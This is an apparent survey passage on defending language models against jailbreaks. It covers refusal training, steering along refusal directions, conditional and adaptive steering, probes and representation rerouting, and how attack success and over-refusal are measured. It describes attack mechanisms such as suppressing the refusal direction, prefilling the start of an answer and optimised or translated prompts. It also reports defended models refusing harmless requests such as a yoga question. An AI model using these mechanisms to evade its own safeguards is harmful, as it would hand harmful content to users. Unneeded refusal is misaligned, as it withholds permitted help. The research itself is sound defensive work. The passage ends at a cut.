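# Runtime interventions and adversarial training as safety defences for language models

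## What the two kinds of defence change in a model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and it also learns things its developer would not want it to tell everyone who asks, such as how to write malware. Developers therefore train the model further to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input written or optimised to make such a model give an answer it learned to refuse. Prompt injection is a related attack in which someone hides an instruction in material the model processes, such as a web page, and the model follows it.

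Refusal training alone protects poorly against jailbreaks, and researchers have tried two main ways of strengthening it. One acts on the internal states that lead to harmful answers. The other, adversarial training, searches for inputs that make the model fail and trains the model to withstand them. One of the best-known methods does not fit the division between runtime and training interventions often used in the literature, and that division also obscures a distinction that matters for the evidence.

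### Refusal training and its weak point

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes two kinds of data for refusal training. Demonstrations pair a harmful request with a suitable refusal, which the model learns to imitate. Preference comparisons pair a request with a harmless answer and a harmful one, and label the harmless one as better. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, or a simpler loss with a similar aim, to make the preferred answer more likely. The training data also includes ordinary helpful conversations, so that the model stays useful instead of refusing every request.

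None of this removes the harmful knowledge. A jailbreak draws out an ability the model already has. *Jailbroken* (2023) contrasts this with older work on adversarial examples, where the attacker wants the network to make a mistake, such as misreading a picture.

The training also seems to have a shallow effect. Shah and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues, who found that most of the effect of current harmlessness fine-tuning comes from changes to the first few tokens of the answer. If so, an attack that gets the model past those tokens should meet little resistance afterwards. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports roughly this result. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, complied with 12.4% of harmful requests when they were made plainly and 84.9% when the attack supplied the start of the answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues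 think refusal training places a refusal state in front of the harmful states but leaves them reachable.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found no correlation between model size and resistance to attack within six model families, in a range from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Resistance differed a great deal between families, which suggests that training data and procedure matter far more than size.

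### Layers, activations and the residual stream

To see what the alternatives act on, it helps to follow one token through the network. The model first turns the token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from this vector and from those of earlier tokens, and adds the update to what is already there:

h(ℓ+1, t) = h(ℓ, t) + u(ℓ, t)

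Here h(ℓ, t), called the activation or hidden state, is the vector at layer ℓ for token t, and u(ℓ, t) is the layer's update. The residual stream is the running sum that all the layers read from and write to. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, and starts again.

Because each layer adds its update to the residual stream, anything a defender or an attacker adds at one layer carries forward to the layers above it. Some properties of the text correspond, at least approximately, to directions in activation space. *Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to find a refusal direction, which is to take the average activations on harmful requests that the model refuses and subtract the average activations on benign requests that it answers. Moving activations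 along this direction makes refusal more likely.

The same kind of intervention can also be used to attack a model. Zou and colleagues shifted the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct along directions of this type, and its compliance with harmful requests rose from 12.4% to 91.2%. This is decent evidence that such directions causally affect the model's behaviour and are more than a statistical by-product of refusal.

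### Two questions that sort the defences

Most taxonomies classify defences by when they act. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) separates training-level from inference-time defences and divides the latter by whether they protect the input, the execution or the output. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) has six stages, from training through input guards to guards on the finished answer. Mazeika and colleagues separate system-level defences, which add safeguards around an unchanged model, from model-level ones, which alter the model. These schemes are reasonable for an engineer deciding where to add a defence, but each would group adversarial training with representation rerouting, even though the two methods have very different targets.

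A better way to classify these defences is by whether they change the model's weights, which are the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model answers, and by whether they work on inputs and outputs or on activations.

| | Works on inputs and outputs | Works on activations |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights stay as they are** | Input and output filters, safety instructions in the prompt | Steering, probes |
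| **Weights change** | Refusal training, adversarial training | Representation rerouting, latent adversarial training |

Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. In the simplest case, this vector is a multiple of the refusal direction. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and predicts a property such as harmfulness, and the system around the model can then halt the answer. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) calls these two jobs mitigation and detection. Both are runtime interventions because they read, change or halt the computation without changing the weights.

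In the bottom row, adversarial training alternates between searching for inputs that make the model misbehave and updating the model to behave well on them. Latent adversarial training uses the same loop but searches for harmful perturbations of the model's activations instead of harmful prompts. Representation rerouting has no search step. It fine-tunes the model so that its activations on harmful text are far from what they were before.

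Representation rerouting, the method behind "circuit breakers", changes the model through fine-tuning. Zou and colleagues write in their abstract that the approach "interrupts the models as they respond with harmful outputs", which could easily be misread as describing a separate monitor that watches the computation and stops it. Their appendix describes 150 steps of fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, small trainable matrices attached to the existing ones, in every linear layer from 0 to 20. The original matrices stay frozen, but the adapters are weights too and take part in every computation, harmful or not, so the user is talking to a different model. *CounterSteer* (2026), which proposes a steering defence against prompt injection, accordingly lists circuit breakers among training-time defences. Zou and colleagues also tested a runtime version, in which a probe checks each token of the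 answer and stops generation if it flags one, and they treat it as an alternative to rerouting.

A defender can act on activations at runtime, as in steering, fine-tune the model to meet a criterion on its activations, as in rerouting, or train it on worst-case inputs, as in adversarial training. Rerouting concerns activations, like steering, and changes weights, like adversarial training, but its results should be treated separately from those of both.

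Steering and probes are extra code around a model, so they protect only a model that the defender runs. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave that code out. A change to the weights is included in the download, although Shah and colleagues note that further fine-tuning can often remove such safeguards too.

Chen and colleagues' own method does not fit neatly into the table. It steers at test time and leaves the language model's weights unchanged, but the steering comes from a small separate network that they train adversarially against simulated jailbroken activations. Adversarial training can therefore be applied to a network other than the language model itself.

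### Attack success rate and the judge behind it

Nearly every result in this field is an attack success rate. Mazeika and colleagues define it, for a harmful behaviour y, an attack g and a model f, as

ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where x₁ to x_N are the test inputs that the attack produces, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to one of them, and c is a judge that returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The formula is trivial. The trouble is in c.

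The crudest judge is keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored the answers in several ways. Attacks that translate the request into a rarely used language succeeded 96.0% of the time under keyword matching and 2.7% of the time under a language-model judge that graded content. When they read the final answers from one model, they found that 31 of 50 had only translated the request back into English. The judges also do not rank consistently from lenient to strict. An attack built on nested fiction scored zero under a fine-tuned classifier and 37.3% under the content judge. The study covers only 50 requests and makes no claim of statistical significance, but gaps this large are probably not due to chance.

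Keyword matching would underrate representation rerouting in particular. A rerouted model may break off into incoherent text without apologising, and a keyword judge would count this as a successful attack. Zou and colleagues evidently saw the problem, because when they counted refusals by their rerouted models, they also checked how improbable the text was.

Three benchmarks have brought some order to this:

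- HarmBench holds 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which combine an image with text. For everything except copyright cases its judge is a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B model, and an answer counts as a success if it clearly attempts the behaviour, even when the attempt is incompetent. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to keep a model's safety apart from its skill.
- JailbreakBench, from Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, pairs 100 harmful behaviours with 100 benign ones on the same topics. A request to plan a fake charity, for instance, has as its twin a request to describe businesses that misused charitable donations.
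- StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, grades how useful the harmful answer would be. A refusal scores zero. Otherwise the judge rates specificity (s) and convincingness (c) from 1 to 5, and the score is (s + c − 2)/8, so a vague and unconvincing answer also scores zero.

The HarmBench and StrongREJECT rules can score the same answer differently without either being wrong. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks which get past safety training tend to make the model less capable, so an attack can produce many attempts at harmful tasks but little usable content. Which score matters depends on whether the concern is that the model complies with a criminal's request or that its answer is useful to the criminal.

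Chao and colleagues also checked six judges against the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and answers. Keyword matching agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time, HarmBench's judge 78.3%, and Llama-3-70B with a suitable prompt 90.7%. HarmBench's judge wrongly counted 26.8% of the unsuccessful cases as successes, which may be partly because it defines success more broadly. Even so, a difference of a few percentage points between defences scored by different judges is very weak evidence that one is better.

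The number of attempts also matters, because one refusal is weak evidence that a model will refuse the next time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, that chance is about 60% after 90 attempts. HarmBench generates only one answer per test input, always choosing the most probable next token. Nguyen and colleagues instead gave Llama 2-7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, with ordinary random sampling and no jailbreak. Their content judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Some of the answers were incoherent, and nobody had validated the judge against human labels, so the exact figure is uncertain.

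### Counting refusals of harmless requests

A defence can reduce its attack success rate to zero by refusing everything, so over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, must be measured too. The standard test is *XSTest* (2023), a small hand-written set of 250 safe prompts that look dangerous and 200 unsafe counterparts. A typical safe prompt contains an alarming phrase such as "kill a process", an example that *CourtGuard* (2026) uses. *OR-Bench* (2024) is a larger set with the same purpose. It includes 600 toxic prompts as a control, because a model that answered everything would otherwise appear well calibrated. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that XSTest may have become easy for the strongest models, and *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) addresses similar limits with 580 prompts and a separate test of multi-turn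 conversations.

Zou and colleagues included XSTest in the training data used to teach their rerouted models what to leave unchanged, so a good XSTest score for those models would show little. They measured over-refusal with 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how likely models were to refuse harmful and benign queries, before and after adding a defence. Some defences raised both probabilities, making over-refusal more likely. The paper calls this safety shift. Other defences widened the gap between the two probabilities, which it calls harmfulness discrimination. Fine-tuning on safety examples caused a safety shift in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. On one test, the share of harmful queries it blocked rose from 14% to 50%, while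 the share of benign queries it answered fell from 97% to 88%.

### What the attacker can see, and when the attack is made

Attackers differ in how much access they have to the model. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and see outputs, as any customer can. With white-box access, they have the weights and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would alter the output. JailbreakBench also tracks an intermediate level, where the attacker sees the probabilities the model assigns to each token. White-box access is realistic for any model whose weights are public. Some white-box attacks, such as those that optimise the input vectors directly without producing readable text, are mainly used to approximate the worst case.

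When the attack was developed matters at least as much. A static attack exists before the defence does, and the tester replays it. An attacker develops an adaptive attack against the defended model itself. Chao and colleagues point out that attacks carried over from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. A defence that stops every prompt in an old collection may not work on any other prompts. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for their probes, which they tested only against attackers who did not know a probe was there.

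### The three points of dispute

The first dispute is whether a defence holds against attacks it was not built for. Zou and colleagues argue that the representation behind a harmful output does not depend on the attack that elicited it, so a defence that acts on activations should also cover unforeseen attacks. Mazeika and colleagues found that adversarial training improved robustness broadly, but less so against attacks unlike the one used in training. Neither the argument nor the finding settles what happens when a capable attacker targets the defence directly.

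Second, a defence can make a model refuse harmless requests, reduce its general ability, or require more computation during training or for every answer. A runtime intervention and a fine-tuned model can reach the same attack success rate while placing these burdens on quite different people.

The third question is whether one defence can cover text, images and speech. A vision-language model converts a picture into vectors that enter the same residual stream as the words, so a defence on activations might work whatever form the request takes. That depends on whether a harmful image and a harmful sentence produce similar activations, which only experiments on such models can establish.

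## Reading and steering activations while the model runs

Runtime intervention has practical advantages over retraining. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the developer doesn't have to pay for a training run. The strength of the intervention is usually a single number, which the developer can raise for a public chatbot and lower for a team of security researchers. If the intervention causes problems, the developer can switch it off and restore the original model exactly. It is also quick to set up. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) report in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* that most of their experiments take less than an hour to reproduce.

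None of this would help unless the activations held something simple enough to push on. The best-known evidence that they do concerns refusal.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at every layer, at the few formatting tokens that come between the end of the user's text and the start of the answer. For each layer ℓ and token position i they computed

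r(ℓ, i) = μ(ℓ, i) − ν(ℓ, i)

where μ is the mean activation over the harmful instructions and ν the mean over the harmless ones. This technique is called difference-in-means. It produces one candidate vector for every pair of layer and position, and Arditi and colleagues chose among the candidates by testing them on 32 further instructions of each kind. They wanted a vector that caused refusal when they added it, prevented refusal when they removed it, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour as little as possible.

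The steering update is then

h′ = h + λr

where λ is the strength. Arditi and colleagues used λ = 1, at the layer the vector came from and at every token. The models began refusing harmless instructions that they normally answer. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction had the opposite effect, and the models complied with harmful requests.

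The experiment does not establish what r represents. The harmful instructions were also the ones the models refused, so r could represent the harmfulness of the request, the model's upcoming refusal, or a mixture of the two.

### Pushing every prompt by the same amount

A made-up example shows what can go wrong when a defender applies this update to every user's requests. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, with a benign mean of (1, 0) and a harmful mean of (1, 4), so r = (0, 4). The model refuses once the second coordinate reaches 2.5. An attacker disguises a harmful request so that its activation is (2, 1), and the model answers it.

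| Strength | Disguised harmful request | Average benign request |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | (2, 1): answers | (1, 0): answers |
| λ = 0.5 | (2, 3): refuses | (1, 2): answers |
| λ = 0.75 | (2, 4): refuses | (1, 3): refuses |

Any strength from 0.375 up to just under 0.625 gives the right result in both columns. However, some benign requests look alarming. Suppose a question about how to kill a computer process sits at (1, 1.2). At λ = 0.5, its second coordinate rises to 3.2 and the model refuses. Any strength that makes the model refuse the disguised request will also make it refuse this question, because the question started nearer to refusal and steering adds the same vector to both. In the example, steering with λ = 0.5 has the same effect as lowering the refusal threshold from 2.5 to 0.5.

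In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) added a refusal vector to Llama-3.1-8B's activations on every prompt and tested seven kinds of jailbreak. They report a defence success rate, the share of attack prompts that fail to get a harmful answer, of 100% for all seven. However, the model's compliance with the safe prompts in XSTest fell from 92.4% to 4.0%. Qwen2.5-7B, steered the same way, still complied with 71.6% of the safe XSTest prompts, but its accuracy on grade-school mathematics dropped from 96% to 1%. Checking only whether the model refused safe prompts containing alarming phrases would have missed most of that damage.

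In the example, the disguised request has a first coordinate of 2, while both benign requests have a first coordinate of 1. A defence could use this difference to push only the disguised request.

### Looking for a better vector

Choosing the vector more carefully may not avoid the problem, because several results since 2024 suggest that refusal is more complicated than a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of them. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions, any of which can produce or suppress refusal. Another team extracted a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens that follow, and showed that a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. This is encouraging for defenders, because a successful jailbreak may leave evidence in the activations.

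*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 types of refusal, including those based on safety, a missing ability, or an overly vague request. The directions differed, and similar types clustered together, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. If that holds generally, a defender cannot gain much selectivity by switching from one refusal direction to another.

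The same work explains the pattern with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σ aⱼdⱼ

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j, aⱼ is how active that feature is, b is a constant, and most of the aⱼ are zero for any given token. The 11 types of refusal shared a core of features, and each type also had further features that mainly affected the style of the refusal.

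A defender can also steer the model by raising the activity of a feature linked to refusal. Raising aⱼ by some amount adds that multiple of dⱼ to the activation, so this is ordinary steering with a vector that is easier to interpret. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien et al., 2024) found that this made the model more resistant to jailbreaks in both single-turn and multi-turn conversations, but also lowered its scores on general benchmarks with no obvious connection to refusal. This suggests that changing even an interpretable feature can affect the model's other abilities.

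Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Antidote*, took a different approach, and kept the direction but changed only part of the activation. Their method has four steps:

1. Record the activation at the last token of many benign and harmful prompts, with no jailbreaks among them.
2. Find the direction along which these activations vary most, using principal component analysis, and call it d.
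3. Build a mask m that keeps the roughly 5% of coordinates where d is largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero.
4. At run time, add α(d ⊙ m) to the activation, where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate and α is the strength.

Averaged over ten attacks, the defence success rate rose from 61.4% to 100% for Llama-3-70B and from 63.1% to 78.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. The method can also be added to a fine-tuned defence. It raised the rate from 77.0% to 99.6% for a Llama-3-8B already trained with representation rerouting. On a benchmark where a judge compares answers to ordinary instructions with the original model's answers, the defended models did about as well as before.

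On Llama-3.1-8B, a defence that paraphrases each prompt several times and combines the answers reached 86.6%, better than Jailbreak Antidote. But the judge preferred the paraphrasing defence's answers to the original ones only 26.6% of the time, compared with 51.9% for Jailbreak Antidote.

Shen and colleagues take the success of the 5% mask as evidence that models store safety information sparsely. Choosing the largest coordinates did usually work better than choosing coordinates at random. But at a fixed α the masked vector is also shorter than the full one, so some of the benefit to ordinary answers may come from making a smaller change to the activations. The method also applies the same vector to every prompt, and the benchmark of ordinary instructions would provide little evidence about refusals of borderline requests.

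### Steering only when a condition holds

Lee and colleagues proposed conditional activation steering, or CAST, which first checks whether a prompt belongs to a category that the model should refuse. It uses two vectors per layer. The refusal vector v comes from comparing 100 harmless instructions followed by the opening of a refusal with the same instructions followed by the opening of a compliant answer. Because the instructions are the same in both sets, v should capture refusal and not harmfulness. The condition vector c comes from comparing 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with the same number of benign ones, and should capture harmfulness.

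The update is

h′ = h + f(s)·αv, with s = sim(h, proj_c h)

where proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c and sim is cosine similarity. With a little algebra, s equals |h·c| / (|h||c|), the share of the activation's length that lies along c in either direction. (The implementation also passes the projection through a squashing function, which changes the values somewhat.) The function f returns 1 if s is on the chosen side of a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. A search over the training prompts picks the layer, the threshold and which side counts as harmful. For Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion parameters, the search settled on layer 7, and the rule was to steer whenever s fell below 0.048.

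When f is 0, the added term is zero and the user gets the original model's answer word for word. Fine-tuning cannot guarantee this. CAST can still do harm, but only on prompts that meet the condition.

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. With CAST, Qwen 1.5 Chat refused 90.7% of the harmful prompts, up from 45.8%, and 2.2% of the harmless ones, up from zero. Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. The researchers also combined conditions into rules, such as refusing anything that is hate speech or a request for a legal opinion. Reversing the comparison makes a model refuse everything outside a chosen subject, which could suit a health assistant. This worked best when the permitted subject was very different from the others.

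The harmful prompts in that test were plain requests without jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are often attempts to make harmful requests look benign, and the condition depends on telling the two apart. In *AdaSteer*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested CAST against seven kinds of jailbreak, and it raised average defence success on Qwen2.5-7B only from 41.4% to 42.0%. They think the condition separates ordinary harmful prompts from benign ones but misses harmful prompts written to resemble benign ones.

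The condition can also fire on the wrong inputs. In tests by Sheng and colleagues, all three models with CAST scored 0% on both mathematics benchmarks, although they still answered most of the safe XSTest prompts. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the condition classifying mathematics problems as malicious. This is plausible, because the search sets the threshold using harmful prompts and everyday instructions, and doesn't control how the condition treats inputs unlike either. A developer could probably fix this fault by adding mathematics to the benign examples, but would first have to know about it.

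CAST has become a common baseline. It is implemented in both *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of the collateral damage from editing activations, and *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which proposes editing weights instead. According to *C-ΔΘ*, the check runs only while the model reads the prompt, to save computation. Harm that first becomes apparent in the answer would therefore not trigger steering.

### Setting the strength from the prompt itself

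CAST's steering strength is either zero or α. Zhao and colleagues' AdaSteer computes a strength for each prompt from two measurements. The first uses a rejection direction, the mean activation of harmful prompts the model refuses minus the mean of harmful prompts it answers. The second uses a harmfulness direction, the mean of benign prompts the model answers minus the mean of harmful prompts it answers. Because the model answers both groups of prompts used to compute the harmfulness direction, that direction should have little to do with refusal. Higher values along it mean a safer prompt.

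The position of a prompt along either direction d is

pos = (h − μ)·d

where μ is the mean activation of harmful prompts the model answers. Zhao and colleagues measured average positions on Llama-3.1-8B for prompts that the undefended model answers. Along the rejection direction, the seven kinds of jailbreak ranged from about −75 to −26, and three sets of benign prompts from about −51 to −41. The benign prompts fall in the middle of the jailbreaks, so a threshold on refusal alone could never separate them. This is the "kill a process" problem from the invented example. Along the harmfulness direction, all seven jailbreak averages were negative and all three benign averages were positive.

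The update adds a push towards refusal and a push towards compliance:

h′ = h + λᵣv_R + λ_c v_H, with λᵣ = wᵣ·pos_R + bᵣ and λ_c = w_c·pos_H + b_c

Zhao and colleagues fit the four constants by finding how much steering each example prompt needs, then adjust them on a small set of jailbreaks that does not overlap with the test set. The average strengths were 0.22 towards refusal and 0.03 towards compliance for prompts from an attack that evolves its wording by genetic search, and 0.09 towards refusal and 0.22 towards compliance for ordinary instructions.

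The formula for v_H makes it a multiple of the rejection direction, so at any one layer the two terms add up to a single push along that line. The harmfulness direction is used only for measurement. This fits the results on the 11 types of refusal, where the choice of steering vector made little difference. The gain seems to come from deciding better how far to push.

Average defence success rose from 41.4% to 91.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 30.3% to 85.9% on Gemma-2-9B. Compliance with safe prompts that sound alarming fell from 95.0% to 91.1% on Qwen2.5 but rose from 86.3% to 92.8% on Gemma-2. When Zhao and colleagues removed the compliance term on Qwen2.5, defence success rose slightly to 92.9%, but compliance fell to 79.6%.

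### Making the push vanish on benign prompts

AlphaSteer, from Sheng and colleagues, replaces the fixed vector with a matrix Δ that computes a push from the activation itself:

h′ = h + λΔh

Sheng and colleagues use three steps to make Δh zero on benign prompts and equal to the refusal vector r on malicious ones.

First, they stack the activations of many benign prompts as the columns of a matrix H_b and find its left null space, the directions orthogonal to every column. These directions are spanned by the eigenvectors of H_b H_bᵀ with eigenvalue zero. If the columns of Û are those eigenvectors, the projection P = ÛÛᵀ removes any component in the span of the benign activations and keeps the rest, so PH_b = 0.

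Next, they require Δ to have the form Δ̃P, so that Δ sends every benign activation in the sample to zero, whatever Δ̃ is.

Finally, they choose Δ̃ so that malicious activations H_m land on the refusal vector, by minimising

‖Δ̃PH_m − R‖ + α‖Δ̃P‖

where every column of R is a copy of r and α penalises large matrices to prevent overfitting. The problem has a closed-form solution, so the method needs no gradient descent.

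In the invented example, suppose all the benign prompts in the sample lie along the first axis, so P keeps only the second coordinate. Ignoring the penalty, a Δ fitted to the disguised request at (2, 1) multiplies that coordinate by 4. With λ = 0.5, the disguised request moves to (2, 3) and the model refuses it, while the average benign request at (1, 0) does not move at any strength. But the question about killing a process moves from (1, 1.2) to (1, 3.6), and the model refuses that too. Adding the question to the benign sample would not help, because the benign activations would then span the whole plane and the null space would contain only zero.

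Real activations have thousands of coordinates, which leaves far more room for steering, but a large enough benign sample will have few eigenvalues of exactly zero. Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest ones, up to a chosen percentage, as zero. The guarantee is therefore approximate, and it covers new benign prompts only to the extent that they resemble the sample.

The approximation worked well on the benchmarks. Average defence success on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 20.6% to 97.3%, while XSTest compliance fell from 97.2% to 95.6% and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 96% to 95%. A simpler design may work as well. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) multiplies an ordinary steering vector by one learned number per token, and reports a better trade-off than AlphaSteer on three models. Developers can also use this number to check which words triggered the steering.

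### Learning the correction from one kind of jailbreak

The methods above mostly take a refusal vector as given. In *SafeInt*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead train a small module to move jailbreak activations to where the model already refuses. To check that there was a pattern to learn, they first trained a classifier for each layer of four models to tell apart activations from safe prompts, plainly harmful prompts and jailbreaks. Accuracy stayed above 95% from the tenth or eleventh layer onwards. The classifiers were trained on jailbreaks from only one attack, which appends an optimised string of characters to the request. On a test set with two further kinds of attack, accuracy still exceeded 90% in most layers of three models and mainly in the middle layers of the fourth, Vicuna-7B, which has weaker safety training.

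Shen and colleagues saw something similar in two-dimensional plots of Llama-3.1-8B's activations. Benign and harmful prompts overlap in the early layers and separate in the deeper ones, where jailbreaks fall between them. This is somewhat at odds with CAST, which checks its condition in the first 15 layers because Lee and colleagues found the most reliable signals there. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, since a two-dimensional plot can miss a separation that a classifier would find. Still, the best layer depends on the model and on whether the prompts include jailbreaks.

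SafeInt acts at layer 12:

h̃ = h + Uᵀ(f(h) − Uh)

The matrix U reads a small number of coordinates from the activation, and a learned linear function f gives them new values, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Three losses train the module. The first rewards it when classifiers in later layers label a jailbreak as plainly harmful. The second is a contrastive loss that pulls the activations of jailbreaks towards those of harmful prompts and away from those of safe ones. The third penalises any change to the activations of prompts that are not jailbreaks. Vicuna's score on a conversation benchmark fell from 5.21 to 4.09 without the third loss, but only to 5.09 with it.

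Wu and colleagues trained SafeInt on the optimised-string attack alone, then tested it against others. On Vicuna, the success rate of a genetic-search attack fell from 82% to 2%. For two attacks in which another language model rewrites the request, it fell from 54% to 2% and from 84% to 8%. These drops are large, but each figure comes from only 50 requests, so 2% is a single success. Even zero successes out of 50 would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%.

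Wu and colleagues also tested two attacks that optimise their prompts against the defended model. Neither attack succeeded on one set of requests. On the other set, one attack never succeeded and the other succeeded 6% of the time. Wu and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot access the subspace that U reads because no trace of it appears in the prompt or in gradients the attacker can observe. This seems doubtful for an attacker who has the weights and the module, because the intervention is a linear function and gradients pass through it easily. It is safer to conclude only that two existing algorithms rarely succeeded against the defended model. An attack designed specifically for SafeInt could do better.

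### How far the published comparisons agree

Each of these papers finds its own method ahead of its rivals, and the size of the lead is hard to trust. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer come from overlapping teams with three authors in common. Both papers test Qwen2.5-7B, share six of their seven attacks and use GPT-4o as the judge. Their defence success rates still differ enormously:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Zhao and colleagues | Sheng and colleagues |
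|---|---|---|
| No defence, role-play prompt | 92% | 25% |
| No defence, optimised string | 88% | 22% |
| No defence, genetic search | 47% | 2% |
| CAST, average of seven attacks | 42.0% | 67.3% |
| Jailbreak Antidote, average of seven attacks | 69.6% | 47.1% |

The undefended model looks robust to role-play in one paper and shows almost no resistance to it in the other. The two rival defences also rank in the opposite order. Differences in the harmful requests, the judge's instructions or the tuning of the rival methods probably explain the gaps on the attacks the papers share. One of the seven attacks also differs between the papers, but that cannot explain these gaps.

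Both papers find that conditional or adaptive steering can work better than fixed steering while affecting responses to benign prompts much less. That broad finding is probably right, but a claim that one adaptive method beats another by ten points needs testing by someone who invented neither.

### Stopping the answer instead of changing it

Every conditional method contains a judgement about whether the prompt is harmful. A defender could use that judgement directly and stop the answer. In its simplest form, a probe computes

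p = σ(w·h + b)

where w and b come from training on labelled examples and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. If p exceeds a threshold, the surrounding system ends the answer. A linear probe is this formula alone, and a small neural network in its place can detect patterns that no single direction captures.

Zou and colleagues compared a linear probe and a small neural network probe with representation rerouting on Mistral-7B, with the false-positive rates matched. Average attack success was 80.6% without a defence, 19.0% with the linear probe, 14.3% with the neural network and 11.2% with rerouting. The probes therefore achieved most of the reduction that fine-tuning with rerouting did, without changing the model. However, the attackers did not know about the probes, and one who also optimised against them might well succeed more often.

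Unlike the CAST check, which finishes before the answer begins, these probes can catch a request whose harmful content becomes clear only halfway through the reply. However, checking every token gives the probe many chances to be wrong in a long answer. If it wrongly flagged one harmless token in 10,000, and its errors were independent, it would cut off about 5% of harmless 500-token answers. Errors tend to cluster on neighbouring tokens, so the true figure would be lower, but a developer still has to set the threshold using the error rate per answer rather than per token.

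Probes give developers more control over the effects of a mistake than steering does. Steering that fires wrongly changes the computation, which can cause a refusal, a worse answer or, as with CAST on mathematics, no correct answers at all. When a probe fires wrongly, it only raises an alarm, and the developer can choose whether to end the answer, send it to a slower and more accurate check, or just record it. That flexibility and the small amount of computation probes need help explain why some developers now run them on live traffic.

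## Fine-tuning a model so that harmful representations stop working

A probe can halt a harmful answer, but the model keeps the ability to write it. Representation rerouting, the fine-tuning method behind circuit breakers, tries to remove that ability. Zou and colleagues reason that attackers can keep inventing ways to phrase, disguise or optimise a harmful request, so a defender who trains against known attacks will always be behind. The answers that attackers want, such as working malware or a convincing scam email, form a much smaller set that the defender can describe in advance. If the internal states that produce those answers stop working, it should not matter which attack led the model to them.

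Zou and colleagues also argue that generating text token by token favours the defender. An attack on an image classifier only has to corrupt one decision, whereas an attack on a language model has to keep control until the harmful content is complete, and the answer could break down at any step.

There are endlessly many harmful texts, just as there are endlessly many attacks. The set of harms is "bounded" in the sense the argument needs only if harmful texts share internal states, so that a limited sample can represent the rest. This empirical claim turns out to be only partly true.

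### The circuit breaker set and the retain set

Rerouting needs a circuit breaker set, which contains examples of what to disable, and a retain set, which contains examples of what to leave alone. Zou and colleagues built the circuit breaker set by having a language model without safety training write short harmful requests and answers across many categories. They discarded any example whose wording overlapped heavily with the HarmBench test requests. The retain set contains ordinary instructional conversations and the XSTest prompts.

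Llama-3 has been trained to refuse, so it tends to enter a refusal state when it reads a harmful request, and training on that text could push it away from refusing. The training needs to target the states the model enters after a jailbreak has got past refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the harmful requests from some examples and kept the harmful answers. Without a request to refuse, the model processes the harmful content directly, roughly as it would after a successful attack. They also added refusals to Llama-3's retain set to preserve its tendency to refuse.

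On Llama-3, including the examples designed to bypass refusal reduced average attack success over six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving the refusals out of the retain set reduced it further, to 0.6%, but also made the model worse at ordinary conversation.

When a training example still includes the request, Zou and colleagues apply the rerouting loss to both the request and the answer, so the model can learn to reroute its activations while it is still processing the prompt. When they gave Llama-3 the opening of a harmful answer, its activations moved far from those of the original model before it generated any text. On Mistral-7B, obscuring one key word in the opening delayed this change until the model had started generating. Rerouting therefore acts partly on inputs, despite the emphasis on outputs.

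### How the losses move the activations

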